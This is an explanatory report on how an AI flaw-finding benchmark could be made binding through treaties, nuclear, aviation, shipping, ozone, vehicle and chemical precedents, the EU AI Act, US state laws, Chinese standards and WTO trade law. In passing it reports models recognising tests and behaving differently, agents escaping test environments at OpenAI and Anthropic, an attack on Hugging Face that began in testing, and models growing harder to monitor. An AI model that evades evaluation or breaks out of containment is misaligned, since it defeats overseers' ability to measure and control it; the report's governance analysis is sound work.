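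Embedded evaluators are outside testers who work in a company for months, with access to its staff and internal systems. They can notice things that a visitor would miss, such as employees talking about a model missing from the official list. METR's staff had six days at OpenAI, and with more time they could have checked more of the records of the Hugging Face attack in person.

Evaluators who stay at a company too long may start to see problems from its point of view. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which keeps resident inspectors at nuclear power plants, has moved them between sites for this reason. A company could also hide a project from evaluators by keeping it on a separate network. International teams would raise fears of spying. American and Chinese developers would probably refuse evaluators from each other's countries, so the institution might have to recruit from countries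 that both sides trust.

Companies have successfully resisted inspection before. In the 1990s, according to Belfield, the US drug industry lobbied against checks under the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared losing trade secrets, and the convention still has no inspectors.

### What the IAEA counts

OpenAI's Chris Lehane and Singapore's foreign minister both cited the IAEA as a model in 2026. The IAEA sends inspectors to nuclear sites, promotes peaceful uses of nuclear energy and reports violations to the UN Security Council. Its inspections work by counting material. If a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 200 kg and ships out 180 kg, it should have 520 kg left. If inspectors find only 512 kg, 8 kg is missing, the amount the IAEA treats as enough for a bomb. The measurements have some error, but removing plutonium always reduces the amount left in the plant.

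Checking a benchmark score differs from accounting for plutonium. If a thief copies a model, the developer still has the original, so an inventory would show nothing missing. A better harness can raise a model's score overnight without any new material arriving at the site. A model can also detect that it is being tested and behave differently during the test.

Belfield answers the objection that AI is only software by pointing to the chips, buildings and electricity that training requires. The comparison with nuclear technology is a good one for the training process. The nuclear supply chain has between 6 and 59 manufacturers for each type of export-controlled equipment, whereas many steps in the AI chip supply chain have three or fewer. An agency could register chips and reconcile the numbers much as the IAEA does with plutonium. But Belfield's answer does not cover the trained model, which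 is what a benchmark measures. It also assumes that progress will keep depending on ever more computing, and Belfield accepts that the case would be much weaker if this changed.

Before the Gulf War of 1991, the IAEA inspected Iraq's declared nuclear sites while Iraq ran a secret programme elsewhere, so the inspectors' counts could be correct and still miss the programme. Afterwards, the agency began to use information from national intelligence services and took steps to protect their sources. An AI agency would probably also need tips from intelligence services and whistleblowers, because testing declared models cannot reveal undeclared ones.

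Another part of the nuclear system, the Convention on Nuclear Safety, is a closer parallel to a behavioural test. Under the convention, which the World Internet Conference's report also cites, states describe how they keep their power plants safe and answer questions from other members. National institutes could review each other's test methods and logs in the same way. This would be less intrusive than inspections, but it would depend on honest reports.

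An AI agency would also have to work faster than the IAEA, which, according to Belfield, did not have a standard inspection agreement until thirteen years after its founding. FrontierMath Tier 4 was nearly exhausted as a test after 14 months. If an AI agency took as long as the IAEA and each benchmark lasted 14 months, it would go through about eleven benchmarks before it had a standard inspection agreement.

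The IAEA's compulsory inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty apply only to states without nuclear weapons. The United States and China, which lead in frontier AI, are exempt and accept inspections only at sites they offer voluntarily. Both can also veto Security Council action if the IAEA reports a violation. An AI agency, by contrast, would most need to inspect the states with the most advanced models.

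## How a benchmark could bind states

Under international law, a state takes on a legal duty mainly by agreeing to it, usually in a treaty that its government signs and later ratifies, often after a vote in the national parliament. No international parliament could impose a benchmark on every country. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, states must keep the treaties they have joined, but a treaty creates no duties for an outside state without that state's consent. If 40 countries wrote the flaw-finding benchmark into a treaty and the United States stayed out, the treaty would not bind the United States.

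States can also acquire duties through custom, when they follow a practice consistently and come to regard it as law. Custom can bind states that never signed a treaty, but it usually takes years to form, and only a few governments test frontier models.

### What a resolution, a declaration or the Security Council can do

The UN General Assembly can make binding decisions about the UN's own affairs, such as its budget, but its resolutions on other subjects are recommendations. Even if all 193 members voted for the flaw-finding benchmark, any of them could lawfully ignore it. A resolution can still lead to a treaty. The Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948, and the two covenants that turned most of it into treaty law entered into force in 1976.

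A declaration by heads of government is normally a political promise, but it can be legally binding despite its title. In 1994, the International Court of Justice held that the signed minutes of a meeting between the foreign ministers of Qatar, Bahrain and Saudi Arabia were a binding agreement. The court relied on what the text committed the states to do, even though Bahrain's minister said he had never intended to make such an agreement. The Paris Declaration of November 2026 would probably not be binding under that test, because companies signed it alongside states and its main commitment is to establish a framework that does not exist yet.

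When states join the UN, they agree under its Charter to carry out the Security Council's decisions. If the Council finds a threat to international peace, it can use its powers under Chapter VII of the Charter to bind even states that took no part in the decision. It did this in April 2004 with Resolution 1540, which requires every state to adopt "appropriate effective laws" prohibiting terrorists and other non-state groups from making or acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. States must also secure the related materials and control their export.

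Resolution 1540, which names no country and has no end date, is the closest the UN Security Council has come to passing a general law. A similar resolution could require every state to have its developers' models tested for their ability to help with biological weapons. But Resolution 1540 lets each government decide which laws are "appropriate", and a Council committee reviews reports that the governments write themselves. The first reports were due within six months, but twelve years later more than a dozen states had not sent one.

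A UN Security Council resolution needs nine of 15 votes and no veto from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States. The Council could therefore impose a testing duty on Kenya or Brazil over their objections, but not on China or the United States, which build most frontier models. The United States has already objected to global governance of AI, so it would probably veto anything strict.

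That leaves treaties, which are slow to amend. Benchmarks stop being useful in a year or two, and no parliament will ratify a new set of tasks that often. Older technical treaties faced a milder form of this problem. Their drafters asked states to consent once to an amendment procedure, so that later changes could take effect without a new ratification.

### Aviation: comply, or say that you don't

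The Chicago Convention of 1944 created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency that writes common standards for pilots, aircraft and airports. Article 37 of the convention, printed in ICAO's *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (2000), commits states to seek "the highest practicable degree of uniformity" in their rules. The standards are in annexes. Under Article 90, two-thirds of ICAO's Council, a body of 36 elected states, must vote for a new annex or an amendment to one. The change then takes effect after three months, or longer if the Council chooses, unless a majority of the convention's 193 parties (at least 97) disapprove. With preparation and consultation, the process usually takes about two years.

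A state can still decline to follow a standard. Article 38 requires it to notify ICAO immediately of any difference between its own practice and the standard, and gives it 60 days after an amendment to report that it will not change its rules. A state that departs from a standard breaches the treaty only if it fails to notify ICAO. Even if it does notify ICAO, other states need not recognise a pilot's licence or an aircraft certificate that falls short of ICAO's minimum.

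Since 1999 ICAO has also audited governments, checking whether each state has the laws and inspectors needed to oversee its airlines. Trager and colleagues propose similar audits for AI regulators. In 2015 the auditors found that Thailand was not certifying its airlines properly. Japan and South Korea stopped Thai carriers from adding flights, and ICAO lifted its public warning only in October 2017, after Thailand had recertified the airlines. ICAO could not fine anyone, but other governments and passengers acted on what it published.

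One ICAO standard closely resembles a benchmark threshold. In 2003 ICAO adopted a six-level scale for the spoken English of pilots and air traffic controllers and made level 4 the minimum for international work from March 2008. Many states missed the deadline, and ICAO gave those with a published plan until March 2011. ICAO did not write an exam, so each country chose its own, and a pilot who failed in one country might have passed in another. An AI treaty that set a 60% threshold but left the test to each government would risk the same inconsistency.

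Article 38 would suit an AI treaty's rules on measurement better than its thresholds. A state whose laboratory allowed models one hour per attempt instead of two could say so, and others would know not to compare the scores. The rule is weak for thresholds because a government could announce that it did not apply the 60% line and still comply fully.

### Shipping: silence counts as consent

Under the 1960 version of SOLAS, the main treaty on ship safety, two-thirds of the parties had to accept an amendment before it could enter into force. The parties adopted several sets of amendments between 1966 and 1973, and none ever entered into force. Few governments had strong objections, but most never sent in the paperwork to accept them.

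The 1974 version treats silence as acceptance. A committee of the International Maritime Organization (IMO) adopts a technical amendment by a two-thirds vote. Governments then normally have two years, and never less than one, to object. The amendment fails if more than a third of them object, or if the objectors' merchant fleets make up at least half the world's tonnage. Otherwise it enters into force six months later for every party that has not objected. The shortest time from vote to legal force is therefore 18 months. States came close to that with a security code for ships and ports, which they adopted in December 2002, after the attacks of September 2001, and brought into force in July 2004.

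SOLAS amendments can set the test, the pass mark and the consequence of failing. For example, they can specify how to test a lifeboat, what load it must bear, and that a ship without a valid certificate may not leave port. The country where the ship is registered has the main duty to enforce these rules, but authorities at any port the ship visits can also inspect it.

The tonnage rule would work badly for AI. It protects the states with the most ships from changes they cannot accept. A similar rule based on computing power would let the United States block any amendment on its own, because it has well over half of the computing power in the largest known AI clusters.

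### Ozone: a vote that binds the losers

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits how much of each ozone-depleting gas a country may produce and consume. Its parties can tighten a limit through an "adjustment". If they try and fail to reach consensus, they can adopt it with two-thirds of those voting, including a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. The adjustment binds every party, including those that voted against it, six months after the UN notifies them. A party must circulate its proposal six months before the meeting, so the procedure takes about a year.

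In September 2007 the parties agreed to phase out HCFCs, a family of refrigerant gases, ten years earlier than planned, and the change became law in May 2008. They have adopted every adjustment so far by consensus. The possibility of a vote probably helps them reach consensus, because a reluctant state knows it could be outvoted.

Adjustments can also change part of the measurement. The protocol multiplies each tonne of gas by a factor based on how much ozone the gas destroys, so 100 tonnes of HCFC-22, whose factor is 0.055, count as 5.5 tonnes. If the parties doubled that factor, a country could exceed its limit without releasing any more gas. A correction to the flaw-finding benchmark could push a model over the threshold in the same way.

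The parties can tighten controls by vote only on gases the treaty already lists. Adding a new kind of gas requires a formal amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. Under an AI treaty built on this pattern, the parties could vote to lower a hacking threshold from 60% to 50%, but they would need new ratifications to extend the treaty to pathogen design.

### Vehicles: one crash test for many markets

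A 1958 UN agreement lets states choose which regulations on vehicles and parts to apply. A state that applies a regulation must accept approvals that other participating states grant under it. UN Regulation 94, on frontal collisions, illustrates all four layers. The laboratory drives the car at 56 km/h into a barrier that overlaps part of its front, and instruments in the dummies record the forces. The head injury score may not exceed 1,000. A car that meets this and the other limits gets an approval, and every other state applying the regulation must let it in without repeating the test.

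The parties amend regulations through the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body in Geneva. An amendment needs four-fifths of the votes and takes effect after about six months unless more than a fifth of the states applying the regulation object. New regulations follow a similar process. The Forum adopted one on the cybersecurity of cars in June 2020, and it entered into force in January 2021. A state may continue granting approvals under an earlier version of a regulation, but other states only have to accept approvals under the latest version.

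Neither the United States nor China has joined the agreement. American carmakers certify their own vehicles, and the government checks afterwards. Both countries belong to a separate 1998 agreement on common technical regulations, which does not provide for mutual recognition of approvals. AI may end up with a similar arrangement, in which the two leading states are willing to discuss test methods but unwilling to accept another country's approvals.

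### Chemicals: the method binds and the pass mark does not

The closest precedent for an AI benchmark is the OECD's 1981 decision on Mutual Acceptance of Data. Before then, a company that wanted to sell a new pesticide in several countries often had to repeat the same animal tests for each government. Under the decision, if a laboratory in one member country tests a chemical according to the OECD's test guidelines and its principles of good laboratory practice, every other member must accept the data. OECD decisions bind all members except those that abstain. Several outside countries, including Brazil, India, Singapore and South Africa, have since joined the system. In 2019 the OECD estimated that the system saved governments and industry about €309 million a year.

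Under the decision, each government can choose what to do with the data. Suppose a test finds that a dose of 3,000 milligrams per kilogram of body weight kills half the animals. The UN's system for labelling chemicals has an optional category for lethal doses between 2,000 and 5,000. A country that uses the category would require a warning on the label, while the European Union, which has not adopted it, would not. Neither can require the company to repeat the test.

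For AI, this would mean that a regulator in Tokyo who asked for a flaw-finding score would have to accept one from a properly inspected laboratory in Nairobi. Japan could still act at a score of 50% and Kenya at 60%. The two governments would need to agree only on how to measure, on which they are already fairly close, and could still disagree about how much risk to accept.

The rules on laboratory practice matter as much as the test guidelines. In the 1970s, American investigators found that Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, one of the country's largest testing companies, had falsified safety studies on many products. The US government then wrote rules on how laboratories plan studies, keep records and submit to inspection, and the OECD adopted its own version. National inspectors visit the laboratories, and countries review each other's inspectors. An AI equivalent would cover logs that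 agents cannot alter, the exact model version, containment, and how hard the testers tried to get the model's best performance.

The OECD can also retire a method. It deleted its old test for acute oral poisoning in 2002, once it had three alternatives that used fewer animals. But a new guideline typically takes several years. That is tolerable because a chemical does not change or learn to recognise the test, and because a laboratory can follow a published guideline without revealing anything sensitive. An AI treaty could copy the duty to accept results, but it would need something much faster, and partly secret, in place of the guidelines. It would also need a separate rule on whether anyone must test at all, because the OECD decision requires states to accept data but not to ask for any.

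### The precedents compared

All five create duties for states, but at different layers. World trade rules can also give an international standard some legal weight, by a different route.

| Subject | Layers fixed for states | Who keeps the method | Time for a change | A state's way out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | Measure and threshold, unless the state notifies a difference | ICAO's Council | About two years in all | Notify a difference |
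| Shipping | Measure, threshold and consequence | An IMO committee | At least 18 months after the vote | Object before the deadline |
| Ozone | Threshold, and the factors used in measuring | The parties, with expert panels | About a year | Leave the protocol |
| Vehicles | All four, for regulations the state applies | The World Forum | About six months after the vote | Stop applying the regulation |
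| Chemicals | Measure, and a duty to accept its results | National coordinators at the OECD | Usually several years | Abstain from the decision |

Even the six months for vehicles would be slow for a benchmark that lasts little more than a year. The faster procedures also tend to let states opt out more easily. The ozone treaty is the exception, and it had unusual advantages: a few companies made the gases, substitutes were becoming available, and scientists could measure the damage.

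### The AI treaty that already exists

The only binding treaty specifically on AI uses none of these procedures. The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation of 46 states separate from the European Union, opened this treaty, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, for signature in September 2024. The Dutch government's treaty record, Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, listed 21 signatories as of 23 October 2026, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan. Only the European Union had ratified it, on 15 May 2026.

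The convention needs five ratifications, including at least three from member states of the Council of Europe. The EU's ratification counts toward the five but not the three, so four more signatories must ratify, at least three of them member states. The convention then enters into force after at least three months. If all four had ratified on 4 December 2026, it would have entered into force on 1 April 2027.

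The international lawyer Mujib Jimoh calls this "expressive hard law", according to Portfolio's Hungarian article *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026). The treaty has the form of binding law, but governments have so far used it mainly to express support for a principle, and they get credit for that when they sign. Signing does have a small legal effect, because the Vienna Convention bars a signatory from defeating the treaty's object and purpose while it decides whether to ratify. Portfolio suggests that some governments are also wary of the conference of parties that would start work once the treaty enters into force, because it could gradually turn broad principles into common expectations.

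Article 16 of the Council of Europe's convention obliges parties to adopt measures that "require, where appropriate, testing" of AI systems before their first use and after significant changes. It does not specify a test, a score or a consequence, and each party decides what is appropriate. Parties must also assess whether to ban certain uses.

Some of the convention's exclusions limit how far it covers frontier AI. It does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also excludes research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A test in which agents escape and reach people's private data might therefore be covered, but an unreleased model kept securely in a laboratory would not be, however dangerous its capabilities.

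Each party may either apply the convention's principles to private companies directly or take "other appropriate measures". Norway chose the first option and Ukraine the second. The EU has declared that it will apply the principles to companies through its AI Act. In *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, Hoxtell (2025) expected the exemptions, including those for most private-sector activity, to limit the convention's effect. The EU's later declaration partly addresses this concern for companies that sell in Europe, although the AI Act would bind them even without the convention.

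The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) sets out a four-stage method for assessing AI systems. An organisation first collects facts about the system and the setting in which people will use it, then consults those whom the system may affect, assesses the possible harms and plans how to reduce them. It considers how serious, widespread, reversible and likely each harm would be. A city that wanted an AI system to rank applicants for public housing could learn a lot from this assessment. But HUDERIA is not a benchmark, because it has no fixed tasks or scoring rule, and two assessors could follow it carefully and reach different conclusions.

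HUDERIA has no legal effect either. The Council of Europe describes it as optional guidance that parties may adapt or replace, and says it is not meant as an aid to interpreting the convention. States that join the convention will have to require some testing, but they will have no common method for it. OECD members, by contrast, have a common method for testing chemicals but can decide what testing to require.

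Adding a benchmark to this convention by amendment would be difficult. Under Article 28, an amendment takes effect 30 days after all parties have accepted it, so a single parliament could hold it up by doing nothing, as happened with shipping amendments before 1974. The preamble allows for further instruments on specific issues, so a group of parties could instead write a separate protocol on testing that bound only those who ratified it. China would be hard to include. It did not take part in the negotiations, so it can join only by invitation after the convention enters into force, and every existing party would have to agree.

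### A convention with a technical annex

The alternative is a new treaty, which Singapore has asked states to consider. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024) proposed a short convention on shared aims, followed by protocols on particular problems. The first protocol, on public safety, would sort AI systems by level of risk. Low-risk systems would need no international rules, and higher-risk ones would need a licence based on common safety standards. Only a joint international laboratory could build very high-risk systems, and nobody could build extreme-risk ones until adequate safeguards existed. A council would make political decisions, while an agency would set standards and monitor how states carried them out.

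That split between a council and an agency is useful for a benchmark because it separates choosing a threshold from maintaining the tasks. The invented outline below combines the split with the amendment rules from the older treaties, so that each part of the treaty can be amended as quickly as its contents require.

| Part | What it contains | How it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Main text | Each state requires its developers to have frontier models tested before release, and accepts results from inspected laboratories; the custodian's duties | Amendment that each state ratifies |
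| Annex A: method | What the test claims to measure, harness, error calculation, log checks, containment, grounds for retiring a task set | Two-thirds vote; in force after 90 days unless a third of the parties object; states may notify differences |
| Annex B: thresholds | 60% on the flaw-finding benchmark; above it, a second laboratory tests the safeguards before release | Two-thirds vote, with a majority of states that have frontier developers and a majority of those that do not; binds everyone after 90 days |
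| Register | The current version of the secret tasks, and the score on it that equals the threshold | Custodian's decision with 30 days' notice; a third of the parties can suspend it |

The register would give a version number and a fingerprint of the task file, like the one for a model's weights, without printing the tasks.

States have given similar powers to regulators at home. Scholefield and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act gives the AI Office the job of revising its computing threshold, and that an American executive order, since revoked, gave the Secretary of Commerce a similar job. Proposals differ on how often a threshold needs attention. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would have states meet at least once a year to review one, while Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler think revisions may be needed every couple of months. A conference of governments could manage a yearly review,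 but revisions every couple of months are realistic only for a technical body.

The voting rule in Annex B would be the hardest part to negotiate. If five parties had frontier developers, three of them could join the rest of the membership and impose a threshold on the United States and China. Neither country would be likely to join on those terms. If each had a veto, both might join, but the threshold could then change only when they agreed. States could also drop Annex B and begin with the method alone, as the OECD did for chemicals. That version seems most likely to attract both countries, though it would not oblige anyone to hold back a model.

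### Saturated after two months

Suppose the annexes enter into force on 1 January. On 1 March, two new models score 97% and 98% on the flaw-finding benchmark. Annex A requires the custodian to retire a task set once two models have scored above 90% on it, so the custodian starts the procedure that day.

The 60% threshold still works. Both models are far above it, so their developers must send them to a second laboratory. But the test can no longer distinguish a model slightly above human experts from one far beyond them, so states could not use it to set a second, stricter threshold.

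If the custodian has kept a harder set in reserve, it can quickly run older models on both sets to find the new equivalent of 60%, say 47%, and enter that in the register. The new version takes effect on 31 March. The amendment rules for vehicles would have delayed it until September, even with an immediate vote, and the ozone procedure until the following March. For shipping, a proposal must circulate for six months before the committee considers it, so the new tasks would have arrived after two years, when models might well have exhausted them too.

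This works only while the new tasks fit the old claim, which covers one memory error in a program of up to 10,000 lines. If the custodian can make the test harder only by using programs of a million lines, doing so would change what the test measures. That change requires a vote on Annex A, followed by a 90-day wait.

The quick replacement also leaves open whether governments should adopt a stricter rule for the far more capable models that have now appeared. The custodian has preserved the level of skill that 60% used to represent, and everyone already knew that the two models had passed it. Only governments can adopt a stricter rule, under Annex B. Even if they called a special meeting for May, the rule could not apply before August, and both developers could have released their models by then.

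The treaty therefore needs a default for the months in between. It could let the developers proceed once the second laboratory had finished, or it could hold back any model above 90% until the parties had voted. Holding models back seems the better choice for a serious danger, because a government that wanted to help its own developer would then have a reason to hurry the talks rather than drag them out. The hold would need a time limit, because cheaper models would soon reach 90% as well, and a rule meant for two models could end up stopping 50. But if the limit were, say, 12 months, opponents of a new threshold could wait for the hold to expire.

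National courts could add further delay. In 2006, an environmental group argued in a US federal appeals court that the US government had violated a decision by the parties to the Montreal Protocol about methyl bromide, a pesticide. The court held that such decisions, made after the United States had ratified the protocol, were political commitments that American judges could not enforce. Otherwise, it reasoned, Congress would have handed lawmaking to an international body, which might be unconstitutional. An entry in the custodian's register could meet the same objection. The United States might owe other states a duty to apply version 2 from 31 March, while an American developer could lawfully keep using version 1 until a federal agency adopted the change by regulation, which usually takes many months.

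## How a benchmark could bind companies without a treaty

A benchmark can bind a company without binding any country if a government writes it into domestic law. In the United States, a private association publishes the National Electrical Code, and electricians have no legal duty to follow it until a state or city adopts it. Neighbouring states often apply different editions. A government that adopted the flaw-finding benchmark would have to decide whether its law refers to version 1 or to whichever version the custodian currently uses. The second option keeps the law up to date with new tasks but lets a foreign body change a company's duties.

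### Where a benchmark fits in the EU's AI Act

Several articles of the European Union's AI Act leave room for a benchmark, but they would give it very different amounts of force. Article 15, which covers high-risk systems such as software that ranks job applicants, would give it the least. Under the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 15 Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, the European Commission must "encourage, as appropriate" the development of benchmarks, a duty it could probably meet by holding a few workshops. The European Commission's *Recital 74*, an explanatory passage that creates no duties of its own, adds that the Commission should work with international partners on measurement. Companies also have more time to prepare because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act. The rules for high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027, or in August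 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

Article 51 matters more for frontier AI because it decides which general-purpose models carry "systemic risk", a category that brings extra duties. The European Commission's *Article 51* places a model in this category if it has "high impact capabilities", which evaluators judge with technical tools that include benchmarks. The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has these capabilities. The Commission can also designate a model using the criteria in Annex XIII, such as the model's size, number of business users and benchmark results. The Commission notes that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive.

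The Commission must update the thresholds and supplement the benchmarks when necessary to reflect the state of the art. It does this through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member governments object, normally within three months. It could therefore add the flaw-finding benchmark, with a threshold of 60%, without a new law. This would make the most difference for a model trained with 8 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the 10²⁵ threshold for the presumption but might still score 62%. The developer could keep selling the model but would have to evaluate it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. As of July 2026, Article 51 still had the original 10²⁵ figure and named no benchmark.

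The Act complicates this by defining high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced models. Once the best models score 98%, a model that scores 62% may no longer qualify, even though it finds flaws as well as it ever did. A benchmark used this way would measure how close a model is to the leaders rather than how dangerous it is.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", according to RGPD's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*. The Act does not list these protocols. Providers can follow the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models or show that another method is adequate. The code lets each company define its own risk tiers, so two companies can follow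 it faithfully and still act at different levels of capability.

A harmonised standard could narrow that freedom. European standards bodies write these standards at the Commission's request. Under Article 40, as printed in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 40 Harmonised Standards and Standardisation Deliverables*, the law presumes that a company following a standard listed in the EU's Official Journal meets the duties the standard covers, including those for general-purpose models. The standard stays voluntary, but a company that uses its own method has to persuade the regulator that it is good enough, a risk most lawyers would advise against. According to RGPD's *Article 40 Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*, the Commission must now request further standards "without undue delay".

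Secret tasks would be hard to include in such a standard. In 2024, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the Commission had to release harmonised standards on toy safety, because they form part of EU law and people must be able to read the law. A harmonised standard could therefore include the flaw-finding benchmark's method but not its 200 secret programs.

The EU has not asked other countries to adopt an EU benchmark. In its statement to the July meeting in Geneva, *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), it offered to share its regulatory experience and called for "internationally validated evidence", but did not propose a common test.

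### What the Commission has done with its powers

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself and impose fines. Under *Article 93* of the EU AI Act, the Commission may "request" that a provider reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A provider that refuses can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with an annual turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million.

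The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August and describes two sets of requests. One covered security, independent evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* names OpenAI and Anthropic among the recipients.

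The Commission then sent both companies further questions about the agents that had escaped from their tests. *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (ECO, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the questions were sent in early November. The Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) notes that it also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Virkkunen acknowledged that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press, although companies must report serious ones. She added that the companies sometimes do not know what their agents are doing.

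Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports, from unnamed sources, that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies. The case could be difficult because the Act exempts research and the agents escaped during testing. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The companies would have a serious counterargument, at least for any model not yet on the market.

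Outside testing could also cause disputes. Virkkunen described the use of external experts as an obligation under the Act for very capable models. Article 55 requires adversarial testing but does not specify who must do it. The voluntary code requires outside evaluators more explicitly, but it allows exceptions. A company that hadn't signed the code might argue that testing by its own staff was enough.

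The Commission also depends heavily on what companies tell it. Uuk describes an open letter in which civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers ask EU leaders to have companies' claims about computing power and test results checked by the EU. The Commission has started building secure environments to test advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), and Mätzler reports that it has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support the work. The harness and tasks those testers choose will matter to every company that sells in Europe, so the EU could end up with its own benchmark before governments agree on a common one.

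### American states and China

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework explaining which capability thresholds they use and how they take account of international standards. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, creates similar duties and gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's SB 315 also requires audits.

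None of the three laws appears to prescribe a common test. An auditor in Illinois could find that two developers had each run every evaluation they promised, but would have no good way to tell whose model was more dangerous. A state could use an international benchmark most quickly by requiring developers to report their scores on it and, for now, letting them set their own thresholds.

Shaik and colleagues point out that China's interim rules on generative AI do not mandate a specific benchmark either. But Chinese officials have set pass marks. Under a technical document of February 2024, which later became a national standard, companies must write at least 2,000 test questions, many of them about political content. At least 90% of the answers in a sample of 1,000 must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a separate set of questions it should not answer, and no more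 than 5% of a set it should answer.

China's standard is formally a recommendation, but companies can hardly ignore it because regulators rely on it when a company registers a public chatbot. Each company writes its own questions, so a 90% score may be much easier to get at one company than at another. China therefore has a threshold, a consequence and a duty, but companies are only partly measured the same way.

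### How a sardine standard gained legal force

World trade law can push a government that regulates AI towards an international standard, though it does not oblige any government to regulate. Article 2.4 of the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade covers technical regulations, which are mandatory rules about a product's characteristics. If a relevant international standard exists or is nearly finished, a government must use it as a basis for the regulation, unless the standard would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim. Article 5.4 creates a similar duty for procedures that check whether products comply, and much of a benchmark would count as such a procedure.

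The best-known dispute over Article 2.4 was about which fish could be sold as sardines. From 1989, the European Communities let sellers label preserved fish "sardines" only if the fish were *Sardina pilchardus*, a species found mainly in European and North African waters. Peru exported a related Pacific species, *Sardinops sagax*. The Codex Alimentarius, a collection of voluntary international food standards, let sellers call that species sardines if they added a word such as "Pacific" or "Peruvian".

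Peru complained in 2001, and the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body ruled in its favour in September 2002. The Europeans had argued that countries had not adopted the Codex standard by consensus, but the judges held that this did not matter. They also found that the European rule contradicted the standard and so could not be based on it. Peru had to prove that the standard would work in Europe, and did so partly with evidence that consumers in most member states did not associate the word "sardines" with one species only. In 2003, the Europeans changed their rule to allow "sardines" alongside the species' scientific name.

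A nonbinding document thus changed the law of a major market, but only because the Europeans had chosen to regulate and another government was willing to bring a case, since companies cannot sue at the WTO. The dispute took more than two years, longer than FrontierMath Tier 4 remained a useful test. A government defending a domestic AI test could also argue that a saturated or leaked international benchmark is ineffective, and it might well win.

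Not every document written by several countries counts as an international standard. In 2012, in a dispute over "dolphin-safe" labels on tuna, the WTO's Appellate Body held that an international standards body must be open to the relevant bodies of all WTO members. The organisation behind the disputed standard failed this test because it admitted new members only by invitation. The Network, which has ten members, would probably fail for the same reason, while an ISO standard would probably qualify.

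Enforcement has weakened since then. The United States has blocked appointments to the Appellate Body, which has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019. The body now has no judges, so a country that loses a case can leave it unresolved by appealing, unless it has joined an alternative arrangement, as the EU and China have.

### A good, a service or neither

The Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade covers goods. Many people use frontier AI by sending a request over the internet to a computer in another country, which looks more like a service. Services are covered by a separate treaty, the General Agreement on Trade in Services, which has a weaker rule on standards. In sectors that a country has agreed to open, judges consider international standards when deciding whether certain licensing and technical requirements are too burdensome, but the country has no general duty to base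 its requirements on those standards.

| How people use the model | Likely treatment | Effect of an international standard |
|---|---|---|
| Inside an imported robot | Good | The government must use it as a basis, with exceptions |
| Through the internet | Probably a service | Judges may take it into account in some sectors |
| As a downloaded file of weights | Disputed | Unsettled |
| Only inside the developer's company | Neither, because nothing is traded | None |

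The internet row reads "probably" because many countries wrote their commitments in the 1990s, under headings such as data processing, and a WTO panel would have to decide whether those headings cover a modern AI model. Delivery over the internet is not itself an obstacle. In 2005 the Appellate Body held, in a case Antigua brought about online betting, that American commitments covered services supplied electronically from abroad. Since 1998, WTO members have discussed how to treat downloaded products, but they have not agreed on whether these are goods.

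The last row may matter most for safety, because the attack on Hugging Face began in an internal test and trade rules would have been irrelevant to it.

EU law largely avoids the problem. The European Commission explains that the AI Act's rules apply to any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based and whether or not it charges for the model. But the rules do not settle how trade judges would classify the model if the United States challenged the Act.

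### Market access as leverage

Macron's idea of making market access conditional on accepting the Paris principles would turn a voluntary text into a strong commercial obligation, since few large developers could afford to lose the European market. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that his government's announcement of the Paris text included no sanctions. Japan's prime minister, who also took part, stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models. Macron would therefore need either a new EU law or a group of governments willing to act together, and not all his co-signatories seem ready for that.

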